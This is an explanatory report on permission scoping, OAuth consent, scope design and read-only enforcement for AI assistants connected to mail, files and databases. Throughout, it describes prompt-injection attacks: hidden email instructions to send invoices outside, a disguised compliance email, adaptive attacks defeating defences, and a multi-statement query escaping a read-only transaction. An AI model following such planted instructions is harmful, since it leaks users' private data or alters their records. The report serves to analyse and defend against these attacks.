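# Permission scoping and trust boundaries for AI assistants that access user data

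## What happens when an assistant reads private data

An AI assistant is a language model in a product that can call tools and read a user's data. Assistants now read people's mail, files, calendars and bank records through connectors, which link the assistant to outside services (OpenAI now calls them apps). Many also keep a memory of past conversations. Permission scoping means deciding which of that data an assistant can reach and what it can do with it. A trust boundary separates parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, so data and instructions must be checked when they cross it.

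Permission scoping and trust boundaries come from ordinary computer security and are much older than language models. They are awkward to apply to assistants because the program that holds the permissions takes instructions in plain language, so anyone who can get text into its input can try to instruct it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a consultant types "summarise this week's client mail" into an assistant with a mail connector. Before the model receives the request, the product has found out which tools the connector offers. Many products do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for offering services' tools to assistants. A tool is one operation, such as "search mail" or "read thread", and the mail service returns each tool's name, description and expected parameters. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets the service vary that list with the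 permissions the user has granted, so a connector without permission to send mail need not offer the model a "send" tool.

The product then passes the model these descriptions, the consultant's sentence and its own standing instructions. The model returns a structured request that names the search tool and gives arguments such as a date range and a folder. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself; either the product's code or the model provider's servers carry out the operation. For the mail search, the product's code contacts the mail service and presents an access token, a credential that the service issued so that the assistant could act for the consultant without the password. The service checks that the token covers reading mail, then returns, say, forty messages.

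The next step matters most for security. The product combines the original conversation, the model's tool request and the text of the results into a new request, which it sends to the model. The model may then request another tool, perhaps to open a long thread, which repeats the process. Otherwise, it writes the summary. Where the provider runs the tools, a single question can trigger several searches before any answer appears. The model writes the search queries, and the consultant may never see them.

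By the end, one context holds the product's instructions, the consultant's request and forty emails by perhaps thirty people. The mail service checked only that the consultant was allowed to read the emails, since controlling access doesn't require checking what they say.

### Data and instructions in one context

Suppose one of the forty messages contains white text on a white background, telling any assistant to collect the week's invoices and send them to an outside address. This is prompt injection, a term the software developer Simon Willison coined in 2022 for text placed in content the model reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that it works because everything the model receives becomes one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and models cannot reliably rank the instructions in it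 by where they came from. The attacker needs no special file format. Microsoft (2025) notes that a plain text file is enough, and a web page, a shared document or the data that a tool returns also works.

Criminals have started to hide instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails, so that the same email targets both the human reader and the software. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found such emails.

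The more effective attacks don't look much like commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email reads like a routine follow-up on a restructuring, with a list of tasks and a passing statement that the reader's assistant has full authorization to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In testing, it worked half the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would find little to flag in such an email. OpenAI compares detecting these attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

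Developers mark which parts of the context come from the user and which are tool output, and training is supposed to give the user's text more authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally distinguish text by these markers. They trained classifiers on models' internal activity, using identical web text in different markers so that the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. They then tried text that sounded like a user but was marked as tool output. In one model, the style outweighed the marker, and the classifier rated the text 88 per cent user and 9 per cent tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2 per cent where this confusion of tool output with user text was lowest and 70 per cent where it was highest.

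David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that older injection bugs are a misleading guide to prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, for example, a web form, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database never executes the input. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from the text so far, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a similarly complete fix.

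Some researchers are trying to build a separation between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the numerical representation of every data token, so that the same word has one internal form as an instruction and another as data. Models trained this way separated the two substantially better and were more resistant to attack on injection benchmarks. This makes injection less likely to succeed, but a security boundary has to prevent it reliably. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still treats stronger separation as a research direction, and rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful but not a hard boundary.

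### The confused deputy

If the assistant forwards the invoices, it uses a valid token that the consultant granted. This makes it a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone else causes it to misuse. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with the story of a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

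Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which it was using for a given write. The remedy was to give the program a reference that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it, so that each write uses authority from only one source. David C doubts that anything similar will work for language models, and describes them as "inherently confusable". A compiler writes its statistics and its debugging output from two separate places in its code, so a programmer can attach the right authority to each. In the mail example, however, the consultant's instruction and the stranger's hidden line reach the model through the same channel, and both lead to the same kind of tool request.

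One rule of thumb, which David C takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who writes to the consultant cannot search the consultant's inbox. Strictly applied, the rule would make the assistant less useful by stopping it from searching the inbox again once it had read the stranger's message.

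OpenAI analyses these attacks in terms of sources and sinks. A source is where hostile text or sensitive data enters the session. A session is one run of the assistant, in which everything it reads shares a context. A sink is any operation that can let data out or do harm. In the consultant's session, the mail search is a source of both sensitive data and hostile text, because it returns the clients' confidential figures along with the stranger's hidden line. The tools that send mail and fetch web pages are sinks.

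One trust boundary runs between the product and the mail service, and the token check enforces it. Another separates the consultant's words from the words of everyone who writes to the consultant. Lecture slides from UT Austin place this second boundary in the model's context, where trusted instructions and untrusted data sit together. Only the model's training enforces it there, unless the product adds a check outside the model.

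### The lethal trifecta

According to Willison, an assistant can lose data to an attacker when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. A mail connector alone provides the first two, because the inbox contains private messages and anyone who knows the user's address can add to it. Any tool that can make a web request provides the third.

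To steal data through an assistant, an attacker has to get hostile text in, use it to steer the assistant to something worth stealing, and make the assistant send that data out. The theft fails if any one of these steps is blocked. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design rule that builds on the trifecta, describes three ways to protect a hypothetical Email-Bot. If the bot reads only mail from trustworthy senders, the hostile instructions never reach it. If it runs in a test environment with no real data, it has nothing to leak. If it can send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, the data doesn't reach the attacker.

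The consultant can hardly remove two of these. Clients are outsiders, so summarizing their mail requires reading outside text, and even a trusted client can unknowingly forward a message containing malicious instructions. The summary is also worthless if the assistant cannot read private correspondence. That leaves the assistant's ability to send data out, which Willison considers generally the easiest part to remove.

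An assistant that cannot send anything out is still not safe in every respect. Willison (2025) acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone who should not have it. The assistant can still delete a thread or cancel a meeting if it has those permissions. Even with read access alone, it can write a false summary, and one that gives the wrong bank details for a client could cost the consultant more than a leaked email would.

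Removing the private data instead leaves other risks. An assistant that can send mail but not read it could still send phishing links to the consultant's colleagues, and Microsoft points out that these messages pass the standard spoofing checks because they do come from the user's account. Things can also go wrong without an attacker. *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security* (Willison, 2025) quotes a Google security paper in which an agent asked to "email Mike about the project update" picks the wrong contact.

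### Limits that hold, and limits that lower the odds

Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail even though the model is unpredictable, from probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed. Restricting a token's permissions is a deterministic defence. If the consultant's token does not cover sending mail, the mail service refuses every attempt to send with it, whatever the model has read. Probabilistic defences include training a model to ignore instructions in emails, screening incoming text with a classifier, and Microsoft's own Spotlighting, which marks or encodes outside text to distinguish it from the user's.

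Probabilistic defences have become fairly good. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. About 3 per cent succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent, though the attackers could see the whole conversation, which a stranger sending an email cannot. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, on a different test, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 2.0 per cent of cases after 15 attempts. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack worked when two safeguards ran alongside the model, one scanning incoming data and the other blocking dangerous actions. Without them, the success rate was 3.7 per cent.

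The reliability of such figures depends on who is attacking. Willison also reports on an October 2025 study of 12 published defences, most of which had originally shown near-zero attack success. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Human attackers beat all twelve. Willison often argues that 99 per cent is a failing grade in application security, because an adversary will look for the remaining 1 per cent. Email makes it easy to try many targets. If a 2 per cent success rate carried over to ordinary inboxes, which is very uncertain, an attacker who reached ten thousand assistants would succeed with about two hundred.

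Deterministic limits guarantee only what their rules cover. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises a finding by the security researcher Johann Rehberger about ChatGPT, which would load images only from approved domains. The approved list included a cloud host where anyone could set up storage and log requests, so private data could still leave even though the software enforced its rule.

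Google and Microsoft both recommend combining defences that offer guarantees with defences that don't. Willison has trouble seeing what the second kind adds. It probably adds something for the client summary, since no permission setting can stop the assistant from reading a hostile email and getting the summary wrong.

The standard advice on permissions is least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs. For AI agents, Microsoft recommends that privileges also be short-lived and end after each use. The client summary requires reading one week of mail, but not sending anything or opening the calendar. Google goes further and proposes that a general-purpose agent's permissions shrink to fit each query. Willison finds this idea intriguing but hard to picture working, because judging what a query needs would probably take another model, which an injection could also sway. Even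 perfectly fitted permissions would leave the stranger's email and the clients' figures in the same context, since the task requires both.

### How much risk is acceptable

The only way to remove the risk entirely is to leave the mail unconnected. If it is connected, someone has to judge how likely an attack is to succeed, how much harm it would do, and how much usefulness a given limit would take away. The autonomy and power that make an agent useful also raise the risk, which Google's paper calls a fundamental tension. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie successfully, so the software caps the refund, which reduces the loss from each lie but doesn't make the worker harder to fool.

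Limits on an assistant vary greatly in how much usefulness they give up for the safety they add. Letting the assistant draft replies but not send them removes a serious harm and adds one click per message for the consultant, while blocking all mail from outsiders eliminates the whole feature. Vendors weigh the same trade-off, and users may not like the result. In August 2025, Rehberger published a series of flaws in AI tools, and vendors had left an alarming number unfixed after 90 or 120 days. Willison thinks fixing most of them would have made the tools much less useful. David C advises that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

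Three limits do much to keep that remaining risk acceptable. Read-only access lets an assistant retrieve data but not create, change, delete or send anything in the connected service. Opt-in connectors stay off until a user or an administrator turns them on. Documented trust boundaries record which parts of the system the developer trusts and which risks it accepts.

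## How access is granted, and how a grant changes afterwards

The consultant's assistant could search the mail only because somebody had connected it to the mail service. In most companies, an administrator makes the connector available, and the user then signs in to the service and agrees to give the assistant access. The sign-in normally uses OAuth, the standard under which the service issues the assistant an access token.

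### The consent flow

OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes how ChatGPT is granted access. An administrator enables a connector to an outside service for the workspace, which is the company's shared ChatGPT account, and can restrict it to certain groups of staff. When a permitted user selects the connector, the browser opens the service's sign-in page. The service then shows a consent screen listing the scopes ChatGPT has requested. A scope is a named permission attached to an access token, such as "read mail". The service issues ChatGPT a token only if the user accepts.

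Before that screen appears, the assistant's software has to choose which scopes to request. Under the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol, a service should list the scopes it needs when it rejects the first unauthorized request, and the software should request those. If the service lists none, the software requests every scope the service publishes as supported. The published list is meant to be the minimum for basic functions, but each service decides which functions are basic.

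For each connected account, OpenAI stores an encrypted, long-lived refresh token. Its software uses this to obtain short-lived access tokens, which it holds in memory only for the length of a call. Neither kind of token enters the model's context, so the model cannot reveal one even if a hostile email contains instructions to do so. This guards against credential theft but not against the confused-deputy problem, since the software still attaches an access token to any permitted request the model makes.

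The connected service may have its own administrator. According to OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT*, a ChatGPT administrator chooses which Drive actions (OpenAI's word for tools) to allow, and a Google Workspace administrator decides whether to approve the scopes those actions need. For Microsoft services, someone with authority over the company's Microsoft accounts has to approve some scopes for the whole organisation. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, the administrator can switch off optional permissions beforehand in ChatGPT, but on Microsoft's confirmation screen must accept the whole request or cancel it.

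Administrators no longer have to turn on every app themselves. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, many apps are on by default in ChatGPT Business, and new Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set enabled. An employee normally still has to sign in to an app before it can reach private data.

Some companies can now skip the employee's authorisation too. Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* describes a beta feature that lets an administrator authorise a connector once through the company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. The administrator picks the scopes and the staff roles, and everyone in those roles has the connector from their first login. The feature supports seven connectors so far, including Asana, Figma and Linear. It helps a company keep personal accounts out of its work tools, and removing a leaver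 from the identity provider also removes their connector access. But an assistant can end up reading an employee's project files without the employee ever seeing a consent screen, because the employer has opted in for them. That may be reasonable for the employer's own data, but it is a weaker protection for anything personal that staff keep in the same account.

### Live, synced and custom connectors

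The three main kinds of connector look much the same to the user but keep the data in different places and check permissions at different times.

| | Live | Synced | Custom MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | In the service, until a request fetches some of it | In an index that the assistant's vendor holds | Wherever the server's operator keeps it |
| Whose access applies | The user's | The user's, according to a copy of the permissions | The user's, or that of a shared credential |
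| When a withdrawn permission takes effect | At the next request | At the next update, up to an hour later in OpenAI's design | Depends on the server |

A live connector fetches data when the model calls it. If the consultant loses access to a folder, the next search no longer returns its files. Text the assistant has already fetched stays in the conversation for as long as the workspace keeps conversations.

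Synced connectors copy the content in advance, split it into chunks and build a search index, which makes searches faster and better. In the version that administrators managed for a whole company, OpenAI used a privileged credential to read everything the administrator had approved. It also copied the file service's lists of who may open what, and its own software, rather than the file service, then decided which results each user could see. OpenAI refreshed the content and permissions every hour, so someone removed from a folder might still find its contents for up to an hour.

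OpenAI has since dropped this design. It first ended sync authorised by individual users, and its current administrator guide states that administrator-managed sync has ended too, which leaves live access. Copied indexes are still in use elsewhere. xAI's *Grok Business / Enterprise*, for example, refers to indexed data that may be deleted when an administrator removes a connector.

A custom MCP connector links the assistant to a server run by the company or a third party. OpenAI does not vet these servers and advises customers to treat anything sent to one as shared outside the company. *AI Identity* (2026) lists several weaknesses in how MCP servers handle permissions. The first is that an agent that has signed in to a server can use every tool there, with no further check for each one. MCP does let a server refuse a call whose token lacks the right scope, but authorization is an optional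 part of the protocol and its quality depends on whoever wrote the server.

Anthropic warns that a custom connector with a shared credential can access whatever that credential can. If an engineer sets up a connector to the customer database with an administrator's key, an intern who uses the connector has the administrator's access.

### The assistant sees what the user can see

An assistant that doesn't use a shared credential inherits the user's own access. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft 365 separates the two cases. A delegated permission lets an application act for a signed-in user and reach only what that user may reach. An application permission works without a signed-in user and can cover the whole organisation's mailboxes, files and chats. An assistant that answers one person's questions should have delegated permission, so that nobody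 can use it to get round the company's file permissions.

An assistant that inherits a user's permissions also inherits any mistakes in them. Suppose that three years ago someone in the consultant's firm accidentally shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company. Hardly anybody opened it, because it sat in a folder they had no reason to visit. When a colleague now asks an assistant what the firm pays its contractors, a search over everything the colleague can open may well return the spreadsheet. It is now much more exposed, even though nobody's permissions have changed. Similarly, an attacker who takes control of the consultant's assistant through a hidden line in an email can search everything that colleagues have ever shared with the consultant, including files the consultant doesn't know about.

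The solution is to correct the sharing permissions, which is slow work in a large company. Meanwhile, administrators can block access to parts of the data. OpenAI lets some Enterprise customers block whole shared drives in Google Drive, allow only certain SharePoint sites, or exclude Outlook messages that carry chosen sensitivity labels. These controls are fairly coarse. The Google Drive control cannot exclude a single folder or file, and the Outlook control does not inspect labels inside attachments. Labels also help only if someone applies them, and the person who accidentally shared the salary spreadsheet probably didn't label it.

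For live access to SharePoint, Microsoft's file and intranet service, OpenAI requires the scopes Sites.Read.All and Files.Read.All, which together cover every site and file the user can open. Microsoft also offers a scope called Sites.Selected, but OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* rules it out for live search. An administrator who wants to limit the assistant to three sites therefore enters them in ChatGPT's settings, and OpenAI's software enforces the list. Microsoft would still accept the same token for any other site the user can open, so the limit would fail if OpenAI's software had a bug or the token leaked.

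### Scopes describe kinds of operation

Suppose the consultant wants a summary of five messages from one client. The assistant needs the "read mail" scope, which covers every message in the mailbox, including old payslips and password resets. Microsoft's scope names, as Longo and colleagues describe them, specify a resource, an operation and sometimes a constraint on reach. For example, User.Read covers the signed-in user's profile, and User.Read.All covers everyone's. Microsoft offers no narrower scope for this task because the naming pattern can't limit access to one client's messages from this week.

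A permission can allow more than the user's task requires. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent asked to send $100 to Bob. The bank can ask the user only whether the agent may make transfers, and if the user agrees, it would accept a transfer of any size to anyone. They argue that finer scopes would not solve this problem, because there would be endless combinations of amount and recipient to cover, and some tasks depend on figures that nobody knows beforehand, such as a quarter of the balance in another account. They instead propose task-scoped authorisation, in which each service determines from the user's request which calls to accept.

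Coarse scopes would matter less if applications requested few of them and disclosed them clearly. Longo and colleagues tried to check this for Microsoft 365, but of the over 8,000 third-party applications they found in Microsoft's stores, they could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Disclosure also depends on the store. When the researchers installed a Wikipedia application through Word, Teams and Microsoft's general marketplace, only Teams gave any information about permissions. The 1,069 figure probably overstates the secrecy somewhat, since some applications request no permissions and the researchers' installer often failed for unrelated reasons.

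Longo and colleagues sorted the applications they could examine into 24 groups by purpose and looked for members whose permissions differed from their peers'. Many requested read and write access across a whole organisation's directory, calendars, chats or files with no clear connection to their purpose. The method finds only applications that are unusual for their group, so if every calendar tool requested too much, none would stand out. Few of these business applications are AI assistants, but an administrator who connects an assistant chooses from the same catalogue of permissions with the same incomplete information.

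### When no permission is the smallest

Least privilege assumes that somebody can tell which of two grants is smaller. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested that assumption on Google's and Microsoft's published tables of which permissions authorise which operations. The Google data covers 23,852 operations across 517 APIs (the interfaces through which programs use its services). The Microsoft data covers 919 named permissions for Graph, the main interface to Microsoft 365.

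Xu measures a grant by the operations it allows. Let M(s) be the set of operations that scope s authorises. A grant F is a set of scopes, and its footprint A(F) is the union of M(s) over all scopes in F. If a task needs the set of operations T, the grant is sufficient when T ⊆ A(F). A sufficient grant is minimal when no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own. If all the minimal grants for a task have the same footprint, least privilege gives a definite answer. If two of them have different footprints, each allows something the other does not, and Xu calls them incomparable.

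This happened for 29.8 per cent of the 493 Microsoft tasks with delegated permissions for work accounts, and 30.7 per cent of the 450 with application permissions. The rate for personal accounts was 33.3 per cent, but that group had only 24 tasks. For Google the rate was 3.2 per cent of 2,822 tasks, which fits with Google's finer scopes for each service. Xu generated the tasks from the tables by grouping operations on the same type of resource, so the rates describe the permission catalogues. How often a working assistant runs into the problem depends on what people ask it to do, and there is no public data on that.

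In one of Xu's examples, the scope "bigquery" is sufficient to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. It authorises 286 operations in 10 services, and 144 of those operations change something. The scope "cloud-platform.read-only" is also sufficient. It authorises 565 operations in 27 services, and Xu classifies 61 of those operations as changing something, using a rule based mainly on the type of web request. An administrator afraid of damaged data would choose the read-only scope. For an assistant that reads strangers' emails, the larger fear may be a leak, and the read-only scope is worse in that respect because it authorises 504 operations that only read, compared with 142 for "bigquery".

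Two minimal grants for the same task can differ greatly in how much they allow. To edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, one minimal grant reaches 6 operations and another reaches 265. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4 by privilege, but in the two large groups of tasks, 67 to 74 per cent of incomparable pairs got the same rating. Much of this is because the scale is coarse. It also gives the same rating to about 61 per cent of pairs in which one grant really is smaller. Microsoft separately marks permissions that it recommends as least privileged, but Xu left those marks out of the analysis. An administrator can use them as a default, though Microsoft's recommendation may not reflect the risks that most concern the company.

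Xu also had six frontier models choose from a mix of minimal and needlessly large grants. The models chose a minimal grant in 99 per cent of 1,708 decisions. In 22 per cent of decisions, however, another available grant was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures (operations, changes, services reached and administrative powers) and better on at least one. Depending on the experiment, the models saw only the permissions' names, or the names with some indication of reach. In a separate experiment where every option was minimal, they chose the one with the fewest operations 55 per cent of the time from names alone and 80 per cent when told how many operations each allowed.

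Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. This would be a modest change to a consent screen, and the second experiment suggests that even a simple count of operations would help. It also leaves the choice to someone who can say whether the company is more concerned about leaks or damage, which a table of permissions doesn't show. Vendors could remove many of the ties by adding scopes between the broad and narrow ones.

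### What changes after approval

A connector's tools and scopes can change after an administrator has reviewed them. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026. In that time, 931 of them, or 37 per cent, changed in some way. Existing connectors gained 1,686 tools and requested 86 new scopes. Twenty-one read-only connectors gained tools that can create, edit or delete data, and 12 individual tools that had been read-only gained the ability to write.

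PromptArmor sells monitoring for these changes, so it benefits if they look alarming. The nine-minute figure in the title counts changes across all the connectors. The average is fewer than three changes per connector in six weeks, but the number varied widely, and PromptArmor logged 310 for the monitoring service Datadog alone. The 21 connectors that lost their read-only status are under 1 per cent of the total, although at the same pace about 7 per cent would lose it in a year. ChatGPT's catalogue nearly doubled over roughly the same period, so many of the 2,517 connectors must have been added partway through, and the share that changes in a full six weeks may be higher than 37 per cent.

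Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24, and the number that can write rose from 3 to 10. At the start, no tools carried a "destructive" flag, which marks tools that can delete or overwrite; by the end, four did. PromptArmor also recorded a rise from zero permission scopes to eight, but the zero may reflect only what the connector's listing declared at the time. Three tools could already write to Dropbox on the first day, which is hard to do without any permission. OpenAI's April 2026 notice, *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps*, had also already listed seven scopes for Dropbox, including one for writing files and one for sharing them. If the zero does reflect only the listing, some of the 86 new scopes may also be old permissions that became visible.

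OpenAI notified administrators that the four connectors had new actions, including write actions, and asked them to review the scopes and reauthorise where needed. PromptArmor found that changes rarely come with notification or renewed consent. Both can be true, since a post on a developer forum reaches only people who read the forum.

Coarse scopes create the more serious gap. Linear's updated connector uses two, "read" and "write". Once a company has granted "write", that scope may also cover a new tool that deletes records, in which case the service has no reason to show another consent screen. In the study, existing connectors gained about twenty tools for every new scope they requested, which suggests that this is common. One scope can properly serve many tools, so the ratio doesn't prove that most of the new tools escaped review, but consent screens tied to scopes could have caught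 at most a small share of them when they were added.

Some changes involve no new tool or scope. PromptArmor counted 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions, which the model relies on to decide when to use a tool. By the end of June, 283 connectors were also giving the model standing instructions through a field that ChatGPT had recently added. Most of these instructions help the model use the connector properly, but the Aleph connector instructs it to submit feedback whenever a tool gives wrong or incomplete results. PromptArmor notes that this feedback could include the sensitive data the user was working on. The consultant who approved a connector in April would not have had a chance to approve an instruction like this.

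### A second AI service behind the connector

A grant can also extend beyond the service named on the consent screen. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and judged that 189 contain tools very likely to call another AI service. Box, for example, offers tools that use its own AI to read a document and answer questions about it. When Claude passes part of a user's question to Box, Box passes the text to a model that the user may never have heard of.

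Zoom's search tool lets users ask about past meetings in ordinary language. According to PromptArmor, Zoom may send each question to any of twelve subprocessors (outside companies that handle data on its behalf) and use any of ten families of models. Each company has its own rules on how long it keeps data, where it processes it and whether it trains on it. Zoom can also change the model behind the tool without visibly changing the connector.

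The share looks much smaller by tool than by connector. PromptArmor flagged 386 of 7,517 tools, about 5 per cent, but its verdicts are estimates because it could not see the processing. A company that already uses Zoom's AI features may also have approved these subprocessors in its contract with Zoom. The risk is greatest where a company reviewed a supplier before the supplier added AI, or reviewed Claude carefully and assumed that no other model would see its data.

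### Fresh consent and new actions

The oldest way to handle a changed grant is to ask the user again. Under MCP's procedure, when the assistant attempts something its token does not cover, the service should refuse and list the missing scopes. The software then requests a new token that covers both these scopes and the ones it already had, and the user returns to the consent screen. OpenAI states that ChatGPT stops the call and starts a new sign-in when a custom connector's scopes have changed.

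Asking for scopes as the need arises should keep early grants small. Xu simulated 23,448 multi-step tasks on Google's services, choosing the narrowest sufficient grant at each step, and at least 98.8 per cent ended with the smallest grant for the whole task. But the MCP procedure only adds scopes, so one that the consultant needed for a single afternoon in March goes into every later request and lasts until somebody disconnects the account or withdraws the permission at the service.

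Permission requests also become less useful if people see too many of them. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, South (2025) expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests and approve them by reflex. Granting broad permission in advance avoids repeated requests but conflicts with least privilege, because nobody knows beforehand what a flexible assistant will need. Some advance approval already happens with Microsoft permissions. OpenAI's review screen for administrators can include permissions marked "upcoming", for actions that are not yet available. An administrator can approve these permissions before the tool that uses them exists, so a new consent screen isn't necessary when the tool is released.

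OpenAI does have a second check at that point, because ChatGPT's action settings are separate from the service's scopes, and approving a scope does not enable an action. For each connector that supports the setting, an administrator chooses how to handle actions added later: enable all of them, enable only read actions, or disable them until someone has reviewed them. Some connectors lack this setting, so the administrator can decide only who has access to them.

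The way an administrator sets a policy affects which future actions it allows. According to the whitepaper, ticking "Read actions" also selects automatic enabling of future read actions, and ticking both "Read actions" and "Write actions" selects it for all future actions. An administrator who ticks both boxes because Dropbox's three current write tools look harmless has also agreed to whatever Dropbox adds next. For custom connectors, the default is stricter, and new tools are off when an administrator refreshes the list. That makes sense for servers that OpenAI has not vetted, but the Dropbox case suggests that well-known suppliers need the same caution.

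With automatic enabling, new tools become available without the user turning each one on, so opting in means trusting the supplier's future decisions as well as the tools already listed. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, observes that OAuth records consent only once, when the user grants it, and that the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. Automatic enabling makes this problem greater, because later calls may use tools that did not exist when the user consented. The consultant keeps some protection, since the service still refuses anything outside the granted scopes, a confirmation prompt may still appear before a new tool writes anything, and the consultant can disconnect the account.

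Disabling new actions restores that idea, but someone then has to review them. Across PromptArmor's whole sample, connectors gained about two tools for every three connectors in six weeks, so a company with twenty average connectors would have had some thirteen tools to review. Popular connectors grow faster. Dropbox, Slack, Miro and Google Drive, which PromptArmor singled out for large changes, had a combined net gain of 72 tools over the period, or about twelve a week. Reviewing that many would be tedious but feasible for one administrator, and it seems worthwhile where the connector reaches client mail or financial records.

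The middle policy, which enables only new read actions, saves the administrator much of this work and keeps out new tools that delete or send. But it depends on correct labels, and because it applies to new actions, it may not catch an existing tool that starts to write, as 12 did during the study. It also lets the assistant gain access to more data without review. For example, a new tool for searching archived mail would be enabled automatically, and a hostile email could then direct the assistant to the archive.

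## What read-only restricts, and where it is enforced

An administrator who enables only read actions relies on some part of the system to block all other actions. That part may be the connected service, the software that chooses the model's tools, a label that the connector's author wrote, or the model itself. Products describe the restriction as "read-only" in all four cases, but the protection is very different in each.

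### What a working read-only limit rules out

If the consultant's mail connector is truly read-only, the assistant cannot delete a client's thread, change a meeting, forward the invoices or order anything through the connected service. Many of the harms this prevents, such as a sent message or an emptied folder, are hard to undo.

With read-only access, the assistant can still disclose data or give a wrong answer based on planted text. If a false summary leads the consultant to pay the wrong account, no restriction on the connector applies, because the consultant makes the payment.

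### Four places to put the limit

The table lists the places where read-only is enforced, from strongest to weakest. The ranking is for a model that has already been steered into attempting a write, since one hostile email can do that.

| Where the limit sits | How it stops a write | What has to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The service's own scope or database role | The service refuses the request | The service's permission check, or the person who granted the access and included too much |
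| The list of tools offered to the model | The model has no write tool to call | The software that keeps the list, or a listed tool that can do more than read |
| A label saying that a tool only reads | The product blocks unlabelled tools or asks the user first | The author of the label, if the product trusts it |
| An instruction in the prompt | The model declines to make the call | Nothing further, because the attempt is itself the failure |

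Most products use several of these controls at once. Protection against writes is then as good as the strongest control that is set up correctly.

### A database role against a wrapped query

Databases show the difference between a limit in the service and a limit in the software in front of it. A mail connector has separate tools for searching and sending. A database connector often has a single tool that accepts any query, so whether a call reads or writes depends on the query the model writes.

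Anthropic published a reference MCP server that let an assistant query a PostgreSQL database, for example to answer questions about a company's customer transactions. The server was supposed to be read-only. According to Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), it ran each of the model's queries inside a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL refuses any write, and then rolled the transaction back. A plain request to delete every table failed, as intended.

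However, the server's database library accepted several statements in one string, so a query could close the read-only transaction and then delete the tables. Once the transaction was closed, PostgreSQL applied only the ordinary rights of the account that the server had logged in with. If that account could delete tables, so could anyone able to influence the query, including a user who asked the chatbot to run it.

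Suppose instead that the administrator gives the server an account whose role can only read two tables. The same query closes the transaction and attempts the deletion, but PostgreSQL rejects it because the role lacks permission to delete. The deletion could succeed only if PostgreSQL's permission system failed or the administrator had granted the role too many rights, whereas with the wrapper alone, one oversight in a short program was enough to allow it.

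The role does not stop an attacker from disabling the tool for everybody, which requires no change to the data. Datadog Security Labs points out that the server reused its database connections, so a setting changed in one call could affect the next user's call. An attacker could close the transaction and set a time limit of one millisecond, after which almost every query on that connection would fail until the server discarded the connection. The fix was to accept only one statement per query and to discard the connection after each call.

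A researcher first reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the project, but the packaged version that people install stayed unpatched. In August 2025, that version still had 21,000 downloads a week.

Other database servers have had similar flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes one whose read-only mode checked whether the query began with "SELECT", which doesn't stop a second statement from following. Amazon's PostgreSQL server used a list of forbidden inputs, and AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reports that the list was incomplete, so a crafted query could change data. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a worse flaw in the same server. Even in its default read-only mode, the server could be made to run operating-system commands on the machine hosting the database. This worked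 only on self-managed databases where the server's role was a superuser or had a specific right to run programs.

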